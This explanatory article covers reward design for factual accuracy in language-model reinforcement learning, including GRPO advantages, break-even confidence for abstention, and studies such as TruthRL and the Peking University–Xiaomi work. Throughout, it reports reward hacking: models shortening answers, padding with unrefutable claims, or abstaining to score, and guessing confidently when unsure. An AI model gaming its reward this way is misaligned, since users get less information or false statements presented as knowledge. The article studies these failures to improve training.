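# Rewards for factual accuracy in reinforcement learning for language models, with and without a supplied document

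## Two kinds of factual task and how a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning for factual accuracy, a language model answers questions, a program scores the answers for truth, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. The program that computes it is called the judge, or in many papers the verifier, and is often itself a language model. A model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The facts it retains from this stage are its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its numerical weights without the source text. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model responds to people.

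Tasks for factual training are either grounded or closed-book. In a grounded task, the model must answer a question from a document or passages supplied with it. In a closed-book task, the model receives only the question and must answer from the knowledge stored in its parameters.

The same question can be closed-book or grounded. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation without supplying a document. ChatGPT gave a title and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave another title, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama a third, at MIT in 2007. Every title and year was wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001). Pasting a library's catalogue entry above the question would make the task grounded, and the model could then copy the answer with little need for its memory. It should follow the entry even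 where its memory is more accurate. If a misprint in the entry gives the year as 2011, the grounded answer is 2011. If the entry leaves the title out, the model should say that the title is missing, even if it remembers the title well. Declining to answer in this way is abstention, which many papers call refusal. In the closed-book version, the model should instead abstain when its memory is too weak to trust.

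Errors divide similarly into intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the text the user supplied, and extrinsic hallucinations, which are false or invented claims about the world. Kalai and colleagues give an intrinsic example in which the question itself contains the evidence. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Definitions vary somewhat. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also counts a failure to follow the user's instructions as intrinsic, and includes wrong relations between real things, such as wrong dates, under extrinsic. A reward has to specify which kind of error it targets. In the misprinted catalogue entry, the true answer, 2001, contradicts the document's 2011, so a judge that checks against the document will score the two answers the opposite way from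 a judge that checks against the world.

A reward can also depend on attribution, meaning that the answer quotes or cites the source that supports a statement. The model is given the source in a grounded task, but in a closed-book task it would have to recall the source as well as the fact.

A closed-book reward still needs a way to establish whether an answer is true. A short answer can be compared with a stored reference answer. A paragraph has no single correct wording, so the judge checks it against hidden evidence, meaning documents given to the judge but not to the model in training. Wang and colleagues, for example, had a language model write open-ended questions from a set of search results, then gave those results only to the judge. The task remains closed-book because the model can draw only on its memory. If the model had also been given the documents, the reward would have strengthened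 reading and done little for recall. Any set of documents will omit some true statements, and the judge can't distinguish these from invented ones.

### From a score to a change in the model

A reward is a single number, and an algorithm has to turn it into changes to billions of weights. A common choice is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model produces a group of several answers, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge scores each one. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. In the form that Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use, the advantage of answer i is

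A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time, the algorithm clips the incentive to push it further in the same direction.

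Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard question. One is correct, four are wrong and three are "I don't know". If the correct answer earns 1 point and the others earn 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The correct answer then has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven each have −0.38, so training discourages the abstentions as strongly as the false statements. If each wrong answer instead gets −1, the mean falls to −0.375 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.70. The advantages become 1.98 for the correct answer, 0.54 for each abstention and −0.90 for each wrong answer, so training now encourages "I don't know".

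When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO also applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. If a long answer contains nine true statements and one false one, and its reward is below the group's mean, the update makes all ten statements less likely.

A model trained this way may also find ways to raise its reward that do not serve the reward's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. If the judge only looks for false statements, the model can score well by saying very little. One common restraint is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, multiplied by a coefficient usually written β. For example, suppose a model at first abstains on half of a set of questions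 and answers the other half, and these are its only two options. If training raises its abstention to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At 99% it is about 0.64. The penalty applies whether or not the change is an improvement, so it slows useful learning as well as reward hacking. Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, leave it out.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

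The eight answers above were short enough for a judge to mark as right or wrong. A longer answer usually contains both right and wrong statements, so the judge begins with claim extraction, in which a language model splits the answer into claims, each a single statement that can be checked independently. The judge then compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported if the evidence entails it, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unsupported if the evidence does neither.

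Suppose the catalogue entry for Kalai's dissertation lists Carnegie Mellon University and the year 2001, and a model writes that Kalai completed it at Carnegie Mellon in 2002 and that it is 140 pages long. The entry supports the university and contradicts the year. The page count is unsupported because the entry doesn't give a length.

The penalty for the page count should depend on the task. If the model was given the entry, it should not have stated a number that the entry lacks, so the unsupported claim is clearly an error. In a closed-book task where only the judge sees the entry, the verdict means only that the judge's documents don't mention the page count, and 140 pages may be correct. A designer can still treat unsupported claims as failures, as Wang and colleagues do with a judge that only separates supported claims from the rest, but the model then loses reward for true details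 that the documents omit. If the designer instead penalizes only contradicted claims, the model can pad its answers with statements too obscure for any document to refute.

The designer must then combine the verdicts into one number, and the length of the answer can strongly affect the result. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is entirely true about 60% of the time, and one with twenty claims about 36% of the time. A reward for the share of true claims has the same expected value for both answers, while a reward that requires every claim to be true strongly favours the shorter one. For long answers, "hallucination rate" can likewise mean either the share of claims that are wrong (5% in this example) or the share of answers containing an error (about 40% for ten claims). The designer also needs a rule for answers that make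 no claims, since these contain no false ones.

### The break-even confidence

Whether a model learns to guess or to abstain depends on how the reward ranks three outcomes. Let a correct answer pay c, a wrong answer w and an abstention a, with c greater than w. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p·c + (1 − p)·w on average. That beats abstaining when

p·c + (1 − p)·w > a, which rearranges to p > (a − w) / (c − w)

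The fraction on the right is the break-even confidence. Above it the model earns more by answering, and below it by abstaining.

| Correct (c) | Abstention (a) | Wrong (w) | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |

If a wrong answer and an abstention receive the same reward, the numerator is zero, so the break-even confidence is also zero. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

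The two rows at 0.5 are equivalent under GRPO, even though one rewards abstaining and the other penalizes mistakes. Doubling every reward in the first of these rows and subtracting 1 gives the other, and the advantage formula cancels both changes. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. So when a reward has only these three outcomes, the choice of values determines only the break-even confidence. This stops being true once the reward includes something else, such as a penalty for bad formatting.

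The model never has to state p, because the share of correct attempts in the group serves as an estimate. An abstention gets a positive advantage when the attempted answers in its group earn less on average than the abstention reward, a, which happens when that share is below the break-even confidence. In the earlier example, one attempt in five was correct. The break-even confidence is 50% with a one-point fine and 0% when only correct answers are rewarded, so abstentions rose in the first case and fell in the second. For this behavior to carry over to new questions, the model also needs some internal sign of which questions it tends to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' internal activations carry such information.

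### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination begins in pretraining and persists because of the zero threshold. They reason that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and they prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that yes-or-no problem. Some facts, such as birthdays, their main example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

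Post-training could fix this, because a model doesn't have to answer. A system that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such marking, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The proof, which they call trivial, uses the same reasoning as the first row of the table. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates, none in the right season. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that guessed a thousand unknown birthdays would score about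 three points and make some 997 false statements, yet still outscore a model that admitted ignorance each time and got zero.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the test's instructions, then giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The break-even confidence is then exactly t. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want the target stated openly because no single level of caution is best under every penalty. A model that can read the target could in principle be the best at every setting.

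The same mathematics applies to a test score and a training reward. The argument about developers' behavior is less certain. Kalai and colleagues show that the main benchmarks reward guessing, and infer that developers who compete on those benchmarks produce models that guess, but they do not measure how strong that influence is.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement learning affects how often models admit they don't know an answer. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did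 not know. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as ones missing an essential quantity. On one such set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the problems before training and 8% after. All four models abstained less after training, and on that set the other three ended at 1% or below.

They also tried to fix this by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, written by OpenAI's o3-mini model, and giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unsolvable test problems, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition questions. The smallest model's abstention rate rose only from 0% to 4%, and it needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems to learn to abstain.

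The effect extended to factual questions. On a set of unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens live, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 9% abstention to 99%. All of the answerable tests in the study were mathematical, so this result cannot show how often the retrained model would also decline ordinary factual questions that it could have answered. Song and colleagues also reward abstaining only when a question has no answer. They give no reward for abstaining when an answer exists but the model does not know it, which is the usual situation in closed-book work. The loss of abstention is not limited to mathematics, since Wei and colleagues found that training for accuracy alone almost eliminated abstention on factual questions.

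### How much leading models guess

Frontier models still differ widely on this. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. When the firm launched it, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*) rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones equally and scores abstentions as zero, so the break-even confidence is 50%. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partially or not at all.

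In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the current table, 4% at its medium setting. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the model's October launch, gave a rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

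A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model has much factual knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the table, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards. A model can also have a high rate when most of its answers are correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test at maximum effort with 79% of questions correct and a net score of 67, which implies wrong answers on about 12% of all questions. Since it did not get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate by the same definition is about 12 out of 21, or 57%.

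## One training run with both kinds of task: the Peking University and Xiaomi study

Wang and colleagues at Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi trained language models on grounded and closed-book questions in the same run. They scored long answers to both kinds of question with the same formula and the same judge. The models were Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-0530 and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which have about 7 and 4 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer.

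### The training questions

The short questions came from three existing collections. TriviaQA supplied trivia questions with stored answers, DeepScaleR supplied competition mathematics problems, and a set that Song and colleagues made with o3-mini supplied unanswerable problems, which made up a quarter of the mathematics. To make a problem unanswerable, o3-mini could delete a necessary fact, make a fact vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or delete the question itself. For example, it changed "the numbers from 1 to 2015" in a problem about subsets to "some positive integers". Two members of Song's team checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of o3-mini's versions correct, so about one in eight of the problems marked unanswerable may be faulty.

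For the grounded long questions, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 texts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each text was between 32,000 and 80,000 characters long, or roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. A language model wrote one question for each text. About 30% of the questions asked for the logic behind something in the text, 23% for a summary and 19% for a comparison. The rest asked about consequences or asked for a worked example of an idea. The model being trained received both the text and the question.

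Wang and colleagues built the closed-book long questions from TriviaQA questions that MiMo answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. MiMo knows these facts unreliably, which gives GRPO both good and bad answers to compare. TriviaQA stores search results with each question, and they kept the questions whose results totalled 500 to 60,000 characters. A language model then used those results to write a broader question. In the example they gave it, a question about who won the 2008 men's final at Wimbledon becomes a request for an introduction to Rafael Nadal and the reason for the nickname "The King of Clay". During training, only the judge received the search results, not MiMo.

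The new question calls for many facts, but the eight attempts tested only one. A model that can sometimes say who won the final may get little else about Nadal right. The selection was also based on what MiMo could recall, and Qwen3-4B may be missing different facts.

For both long sets, the instructions for writing questions required the documents to contain the full answer. The grounded training therefore included no deliberate examples of a document that lacks the answer, the case where a grounded model should abstain.

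### The reward for short answers

A short answer earns 1 point if it matches the stored answer and 0 if it is wrong, while an abstention earns 0.1. If the program can't extract an answer because the format is broken, the model loses 0.2 points. The break-even confidence between guessing and abstaining is (0.1 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 10%, so a model with a 20% chance of being right earns more on average by guessing.

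The printed formula has no separate line for unanswerable problems. Song and colleagues gave 1 point for abstaining on these, and Wang and colleagues would do the same if they stored "I don't know" as the correct answer. In either case, only abstaining earns points on such a problem.

GRPO can encourage abstention at confidences well above 10%, because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight answers has three abstentions and five attempts. If one attempt is correct, each abstention has an advantage of −0.20, which discourages it slightly. If every attempt is wrong, the only rewards in the group are 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The standard deviation is then 0.048, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong answer −0.77. An abstention reward of 0.01 would produce the same advantages in this group.

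When the model has a 20% chance of being right, all five attempts in a group fail about a third of the time. The large push toward abstaining in those groups outweighs the smaller pushes against it in the others. The average advantage of abstaining across many groups stays positive until the model's chance of being right reaches about 26%.

That calculation assumes the training keeps groups with no correct answer. Wang and colleagues followed Xiaomi's earlier training recipe from *MiMo* (2025). It raises the upper limit on clipping, so that a single update can increase a token's probability further, and it uses dynamic sampling, which discards questions that the model always or never gets right. If dynamic sampling counted a mixture of abstentions and wrong answers as complete failure, it would discard the groups that encourage abstention most.

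### The reward for long answers

The reward for a long answer is

reward = S − 0.2·F − 0.2·D

S is 1 if the judge finds every claim supported and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the text contains faults such as garbled passages or meaningless repetition. D penalizes thin answers. It is 1 for an answer that does the minimum, 0.5 for one with some further relevant information and 0 for a rich one.

A clean, rich answer therefore receives 1 and a clean, minimal one 0.8. One unsupported claim reduces these to 0 and −0.2. Adding detail raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of an error-free answer by less than 20 percentage points. In the earlier example, an answer with ten claims was entirely true about 60% of the time and one with twenty about 36%. If the judge counts the shorter answer as minimal and the longer one as rich, their expected rewards are 0.40 and 0.36, so the density penalty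 is too small here to favor the longer answer.

The formula is the same whether or not the model can see the documents, but an unsupported claim is clearly an error only in the grounded task. If a model answering from memory gives Nadal's correct date of birth and the search results do not mention it, S falls to 0, as it would for an invented date.

Under this rule, if the search results omit 5% of the true things a model might say, about 40% of entirely true ten-claim answers will fail. This gives the model an incentive to state only the few facts most likely to appear in any search result. Wang and colleagues do not measure how often true answers failed this way. A design covered later avoids the problem by failing an answer only if the evidence contradicts it.

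### The judge and its debt to FACTS Grounding

The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It was prompted to label each sentence of an answer "supported", "contradictory", "unsupported" or "no_rad". The last label is for sentences that need no source, such as greetings, opinions and disclaimers. Given the context "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits", the sentence "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" is labeled "no_rad". The judge must quote the passage that supports or contradicts a sentence, must not use its own knowledge, and must choose "unsupported" if in doubt. The model in training doesn't have to cite anything, and its answer passes only if every sentence is supported or needs no source.

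The labels and the fruit example come almost unchanged from FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark in which models write long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven judge prompts and compared the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 402 answers. The four-label prompt worked best for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but Gemini still passed 56% of the answers that people had marked as ungrounded, and GPT-4o passed 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with a different sentence-by-sentence prompt and passed 45%. The benchmark averages the three judges' scores, partly because models rated their own answers about 3% higher than other models' answers.

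FACTS Grounding also penalizes evasive answers. A model asked to summarize the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy in a report might write that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". Because such an answer is grounded but almost useless, the judges check separately whether an answer addresses the request. If all three find a major failure, the benchmark counts the answer as inaccurate. This rule lowered the scores of the models tested by 1 to 5 points. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark with two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and kept the rule.

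The reward formula that Wang and colleagues publish has no such rule. Their judge records whether the answer completed the request, but the formula doesn't use that verdict, so only the density penalty deters evasion. This matters most for abstention. "I don't know" contains no sentence that needs a source, so it passes the support check and loses at most 0.2 points to the density penalty. Taken literally, the rules give it at least 0.8 points. Answering would then earn a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model had more than an 80% chance of writing a rich answer with no unsupported claim. On a short question, the model needs only a 10% chance of being right.

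The trained models still answered most long questions, so the judge may have scored abstentions lower than this, or training may not have reached the best strategy. But the formula gives the model a direct incentive to abstain on long questions, whereas Wang and colleagues attribute the abstentions on those questions to caution learned from the short ones.

### Results on short questions

Wang and colleagues report two versions of each model, both trained for 140 steps. In the "answer only" version, the judge read only the final answer to a long question. In the "summary" version, the model also condensed its reasoning into a short summary, and the judge checked the summary.

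The table gives percentages of all questions. SimpleQA is a set of difficult short factual questions. SelfAware (factual) and SUM (mathematical) are the sets of unanswerable questions that Song and colleagues used, and the columns for these two sets show how often the model abstained.

| Model | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | SelfAware abstained | SUM abstained |
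|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, before | 36.5 | 61.5 | 1.9 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 40.6 |
| MiMo, answer only | 43.3 | 26.9 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| MiMo, summary | 45.9 | 27.9 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 33.7 | 65.9 | 2.7 | 70.6 | 53.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, answer only | 41.2 | 18.8 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 93.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, summary | 45.4 | 28.9 | 1.8 | 13.0 | 96.5 | 74.2 |

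A model that abstained on everything would score 100% in the last two columns, since those sets contain no answerable questions. TriviaQA is a better test because abstaining there can reduce the number of correct answers. If the questions that Qwen3-4B got neither right nor wrong were abstentions, its answer-only version abstained on 40% of TriviaQA, up from less than 1%. It also answered more questions correctly than before, so the abstentions did not simply replace correct guesses.

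Accuracy did not improve in the same way on SimpleQA. MiMo stayed near 2% and Qwen3-4B fell from 2.7% to 0.7% in the answer-only version. The models had practised on TriviaQA's training questions, so their higher scores there may reflect better recall of that kind of fact or familiarity with the format. The SimpleQA results are not evidence that the models could recall more obscure facts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns to abstain faster than it learns to answer correctly. On TriviaQA, the share of wrong answers dropped steeply in the first 40 steps, while accuracy rose only a little. Most of MiMo's gain in accuracy came after its rate of wrong answers had levelled off.

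Even after training, each version was right on only 12% to 13% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. A 10% break-even confidence allows this, because one correct answer is worth as much as ten abstentions. A developer who wanted most of the model's attempted answers to be correct would have to raise the abstention reward or penalize mistakes.

The side effects on mathematics differed between the models. On the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, answer-only training raised MiMo's score from 49.2% to 66.6% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 62.5% to 55.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their data were worse than the data Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

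### Results on long answers

The long tests were the public part of FACTS Grounding and two closed-book sets, FActScore and LongFact, with 100 questions from each. FActScore consists of requests for biographies, and LongFact consists of open questions on many topics. For each test, the table gives the percentage of answers with no incorrect claim, the percentage of claims that are correct, and the average number of claims per answer.

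| Test and measure | MiMo, before | MiMo, answer only | MiMo, summary | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, answer only | Qwen3-4B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding: error-free answers (%) | 35.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 47.1 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| FACTS Grounding: correct claims (%) | 85.2 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| FACTS Grounding: claims per answer | 14.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
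| FActScore: error-free answers (%) | 1.0 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 44.2 |
| FActScore: correct claims (%) | 19.1 | 32.7 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 52.2 | 75.7 |
| FActScore: claims per answer | 19.7 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 16.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| LongFact: error-free answers (%) | 32.0 | 43.0 | 51.5 | 38.0 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| LongFact: correct claims (%) | 84.7 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 89.9 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| LongFact: claims per answer | 23.3 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 22.6 | 11.2 | 14.7 |

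The share of error-free answers rose everywhere, but several features of the scoring inflate that measure. The simplest is that it favors short answers. MiMo's answers on FACTS Grounding shrank from 14.2 claims to 6.2 in the answer-only version. Multiplying by the share of correct claims gives about 12 correct claims per answer before training and 6 after. Incorrect claims fell by a larger proportion, from about 2.1 per answer to 0.3.

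The FACTS Grounding scores also came from GPT-OSS-120B, the same judge that had supplied the training reward, so any habit that this judge in particular rated highly would raise them. They aren't comparable with scores on the official leaderboard, which uses other judges and disqualifies evasive answers. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported a top grounding score of 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 4-billion-parameter model with an average of 4.5 claims per answer is unlikely to have really overtaken it.

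Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played no part in the training, judged the two closed-book tests. It had access to web search, so it could confirm true claims that a fixed set of documents would miss. Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as correct, so a model can score by declining to answer. They found by inspection that trained Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the FActScore questions and trained MiMo about 20%. If those abstentions account for 30 of the 44 points that Qwen3-4B scored, it wrote an error-free biography for about 14 questions in 100, or one in five of those it answered. That is still better than the original model's 5 in 100.

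For MiMo, the same subtraction leaves 1.2 percentage points. The answer-only version scored 21.2%, and abstaining on 20% of the questions would account for nearly all of that. The summary version scored 10.0%, which would be impossible if it had abstained on 20% of the questions and each abstention counted as correct, so the 20% figure probably describes the answer-only version.

Counting claims avoids this problem, since an abstention adds none. On FActScore, the original Qwen3-4B produced an average of about 4.8 correct and 11.8 incorrect claims per question. The summary version produced 6.1 correct and 1.9 incorrect. The answer-only version produced 2.7 correct and 2.5 incorrect, so its answers were much less informative despite a nearly identical headline score of 44%. MiMo's correct claims fell slightly in both versions, from 3.8 to about 3.1, while its incorrect ones fell from 15.9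 to 6.5 in the answer-only version and to 8.2 in the summary version.

### Attempts to stop answers from shrinking

Wang and colleagues recognized the short answers as reward hacking and tried two alternatives to the density penalty. In one, a judge compared the trained model's answer with the original model's and awarded a point if the new answer was more informative, regardless of accuracy. This did not noticeably increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the shorter ones, even though it was instructed to ignore accuracy.

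The other alternative rewarded the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained this way wrote more late in training, but they had the lowest accuracy of the three methods on all three long tests. The count gives an invented claim the same credit as a true one. The support check still fails an answer with an invented claim, but when an answer is likely to fail that check anyway, the count still rewards adding as many claims as possible.

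They also tried replacing the all-or-nothing score S with the share of claims that were supported. The proportion of correct claims rose marginally, and the proportion of error-free answers changed little. This suggests that S is not the only cause of the short answers. A share can also reward brevity, because a model can raise it by dropping its least certain claims.

### Scoring the reasoning or only the answer

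A model that reasons before answering may reach a correct answer through false statements, and a reward based only on the answer reinforces those statements too. A judge that also checks the reasoning could address this, but reasoning contains guesses that the model later rejects. If a model trying to date Kalai's dissertation writes "2002? No, it was 2001", the judge may count 2002 as a false claim and penalize the model even though it corrected itself.

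Wang and colleagues compared three methods during training: checking every claim in the reasoning, checking only the answer, and checking the model's summary of its reasoning. Checking all the reasoning improved results on FACTS Grounding but hurt them on LongFact, and it was expensive. They attribute the drop on LongFact to tentative steps being wrongly judged as final claims. They also cite earlier work in which supervising the reasoning directly gave modest gains but could encourage reward hacking.

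The researchers preferred summaries as a compromise, but their final results only partly support this choice. Checking only the answer gave a higher share of error-free answers on FACTS Grounding for both models, and on FActScore for MiMo. Summaries did better for MiMo on LongFact and led Qwen3-4B to write more informative biographies. Each closed-book test had 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

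Other researchers have scored the reasoning more selectively. *KnowRL* (2025) splits the reasoning into single facts, checks them against a knowledge base and adds the result to a reward for the final answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average support for the sentences in the reasoning to the point for a correct answer. Well-supported reasoning can then earn some reward even when the answer is wrong, which gives the model feedback on questions it never gets right.

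*KnowRL* still gives the whole response one reward, which GRPO applies to every token. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) instead gives each sentence of the reasoning its own reward when the final answer is correct. When the judge finds an unfaithful sentence, the method cuts the reasoning off there and has the model continue from the faithful part. This gives a good and a bad continuation of the same text, so the training signal applies to the sentence where they diverge. If the final answer is wrong, every token receives the same answer reward.

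Grounded tasks suit a narrower check of whether the reasoning supports the final decision to answer or abstain. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), some models found the evidence while reasoning but then answered that there was no relevant information. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that supports the decision, computed by a separate language model that estimates whether the reasoning entails it. This avoids penalizing a guess that the reasoning rejects, but it can't detect false reasoning that is consistent with the decision.

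### Abstention when the prompt does not invite it

All the abstention rates in the study depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a model with prompts, half of which told it to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's score on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend that developers put such an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a user's message.

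Surprisingly, training on prompts without the instruction did not help. One likely reason is that GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces. If the model almost never abstains unless told that it may, none of the sampled answers to those prompts is an abstention, and even a large reward for abstaining has no effect.

The same caution applies to Song and colleagues' results. They attached the instruction to every question, and their program looked for the exact words "I don't know". The 99% abstention rate that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached on unanswerable factual questions therefore shows how often it abstained when invited to. Later comparisons have made the difference in prompts explicit. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives models trained with TruthRL a prompt that permits abstention, and gives models trained by some other methods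 a prompt that only asks for an answer.

Inviting a model to abstain can also make it abstain for reasons other than uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions with an extra option such as "Unknown". Models chose the extra option just as often when that word was replaced with an irrelevant one, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Some of the apparent uncertainty was therefore a response to having an extra option. Open questions have no list of options, so the effect may be weaker there.

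A model can learn to abstain without being told to. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a frozen copy of itself whose prompt included an instruction to abstain if a question was unanswerable. They trained it on a single problem, which was about the cost of a payphone call and left out the initial rate. In each of ten updates, the model wrote 32 answers without the instruction in its prompt, and training moved its probabilities for each token toward those of the instructed copy.

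On a mixed test of 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, training raised the model's success on unanswerable questions from 47% to 86% with no instruction in the prompt. The original model reached only 75% when given the instruction at test time. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%, and the trained model wrongly abstained on about 3% of them. Training on the same payphone problem with the missing rate restored brought no improvement.

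The instructed copy provides a target for every token, so this method does not need the model to abstain by chance first. That would explain why it succeeded where reward-based training on uninstructed prompts had failed, but the two studies used different questions, and Li and Gu did not test the explanation. Their unanswerable questions also lacked information that anyone would need to solve them. This differs from the closed-book case in which the question is complete but the model never learned the fact it needs.

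## The same three-way reward with and without retrieved passages: TruthRL

TruthRL trains a model to abstain when it does not know the answer to a question. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, whether or not the model receives retrieved passages. Wei and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Virginia, released TruthRL in September 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. In a summary for general readers, they justify penalizing wrong answers by noting that a made-up answer can be worse than none.

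The judge is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. It receives the question, a stored answer and the trained model's answer, with instructions to assume that the stored answer is always correct.

### Scoring a group of four answers

Suppose a model answers a question four times, giving one correct answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from a binary reward, which treats abstention as an error.

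| Answer | Three-way reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

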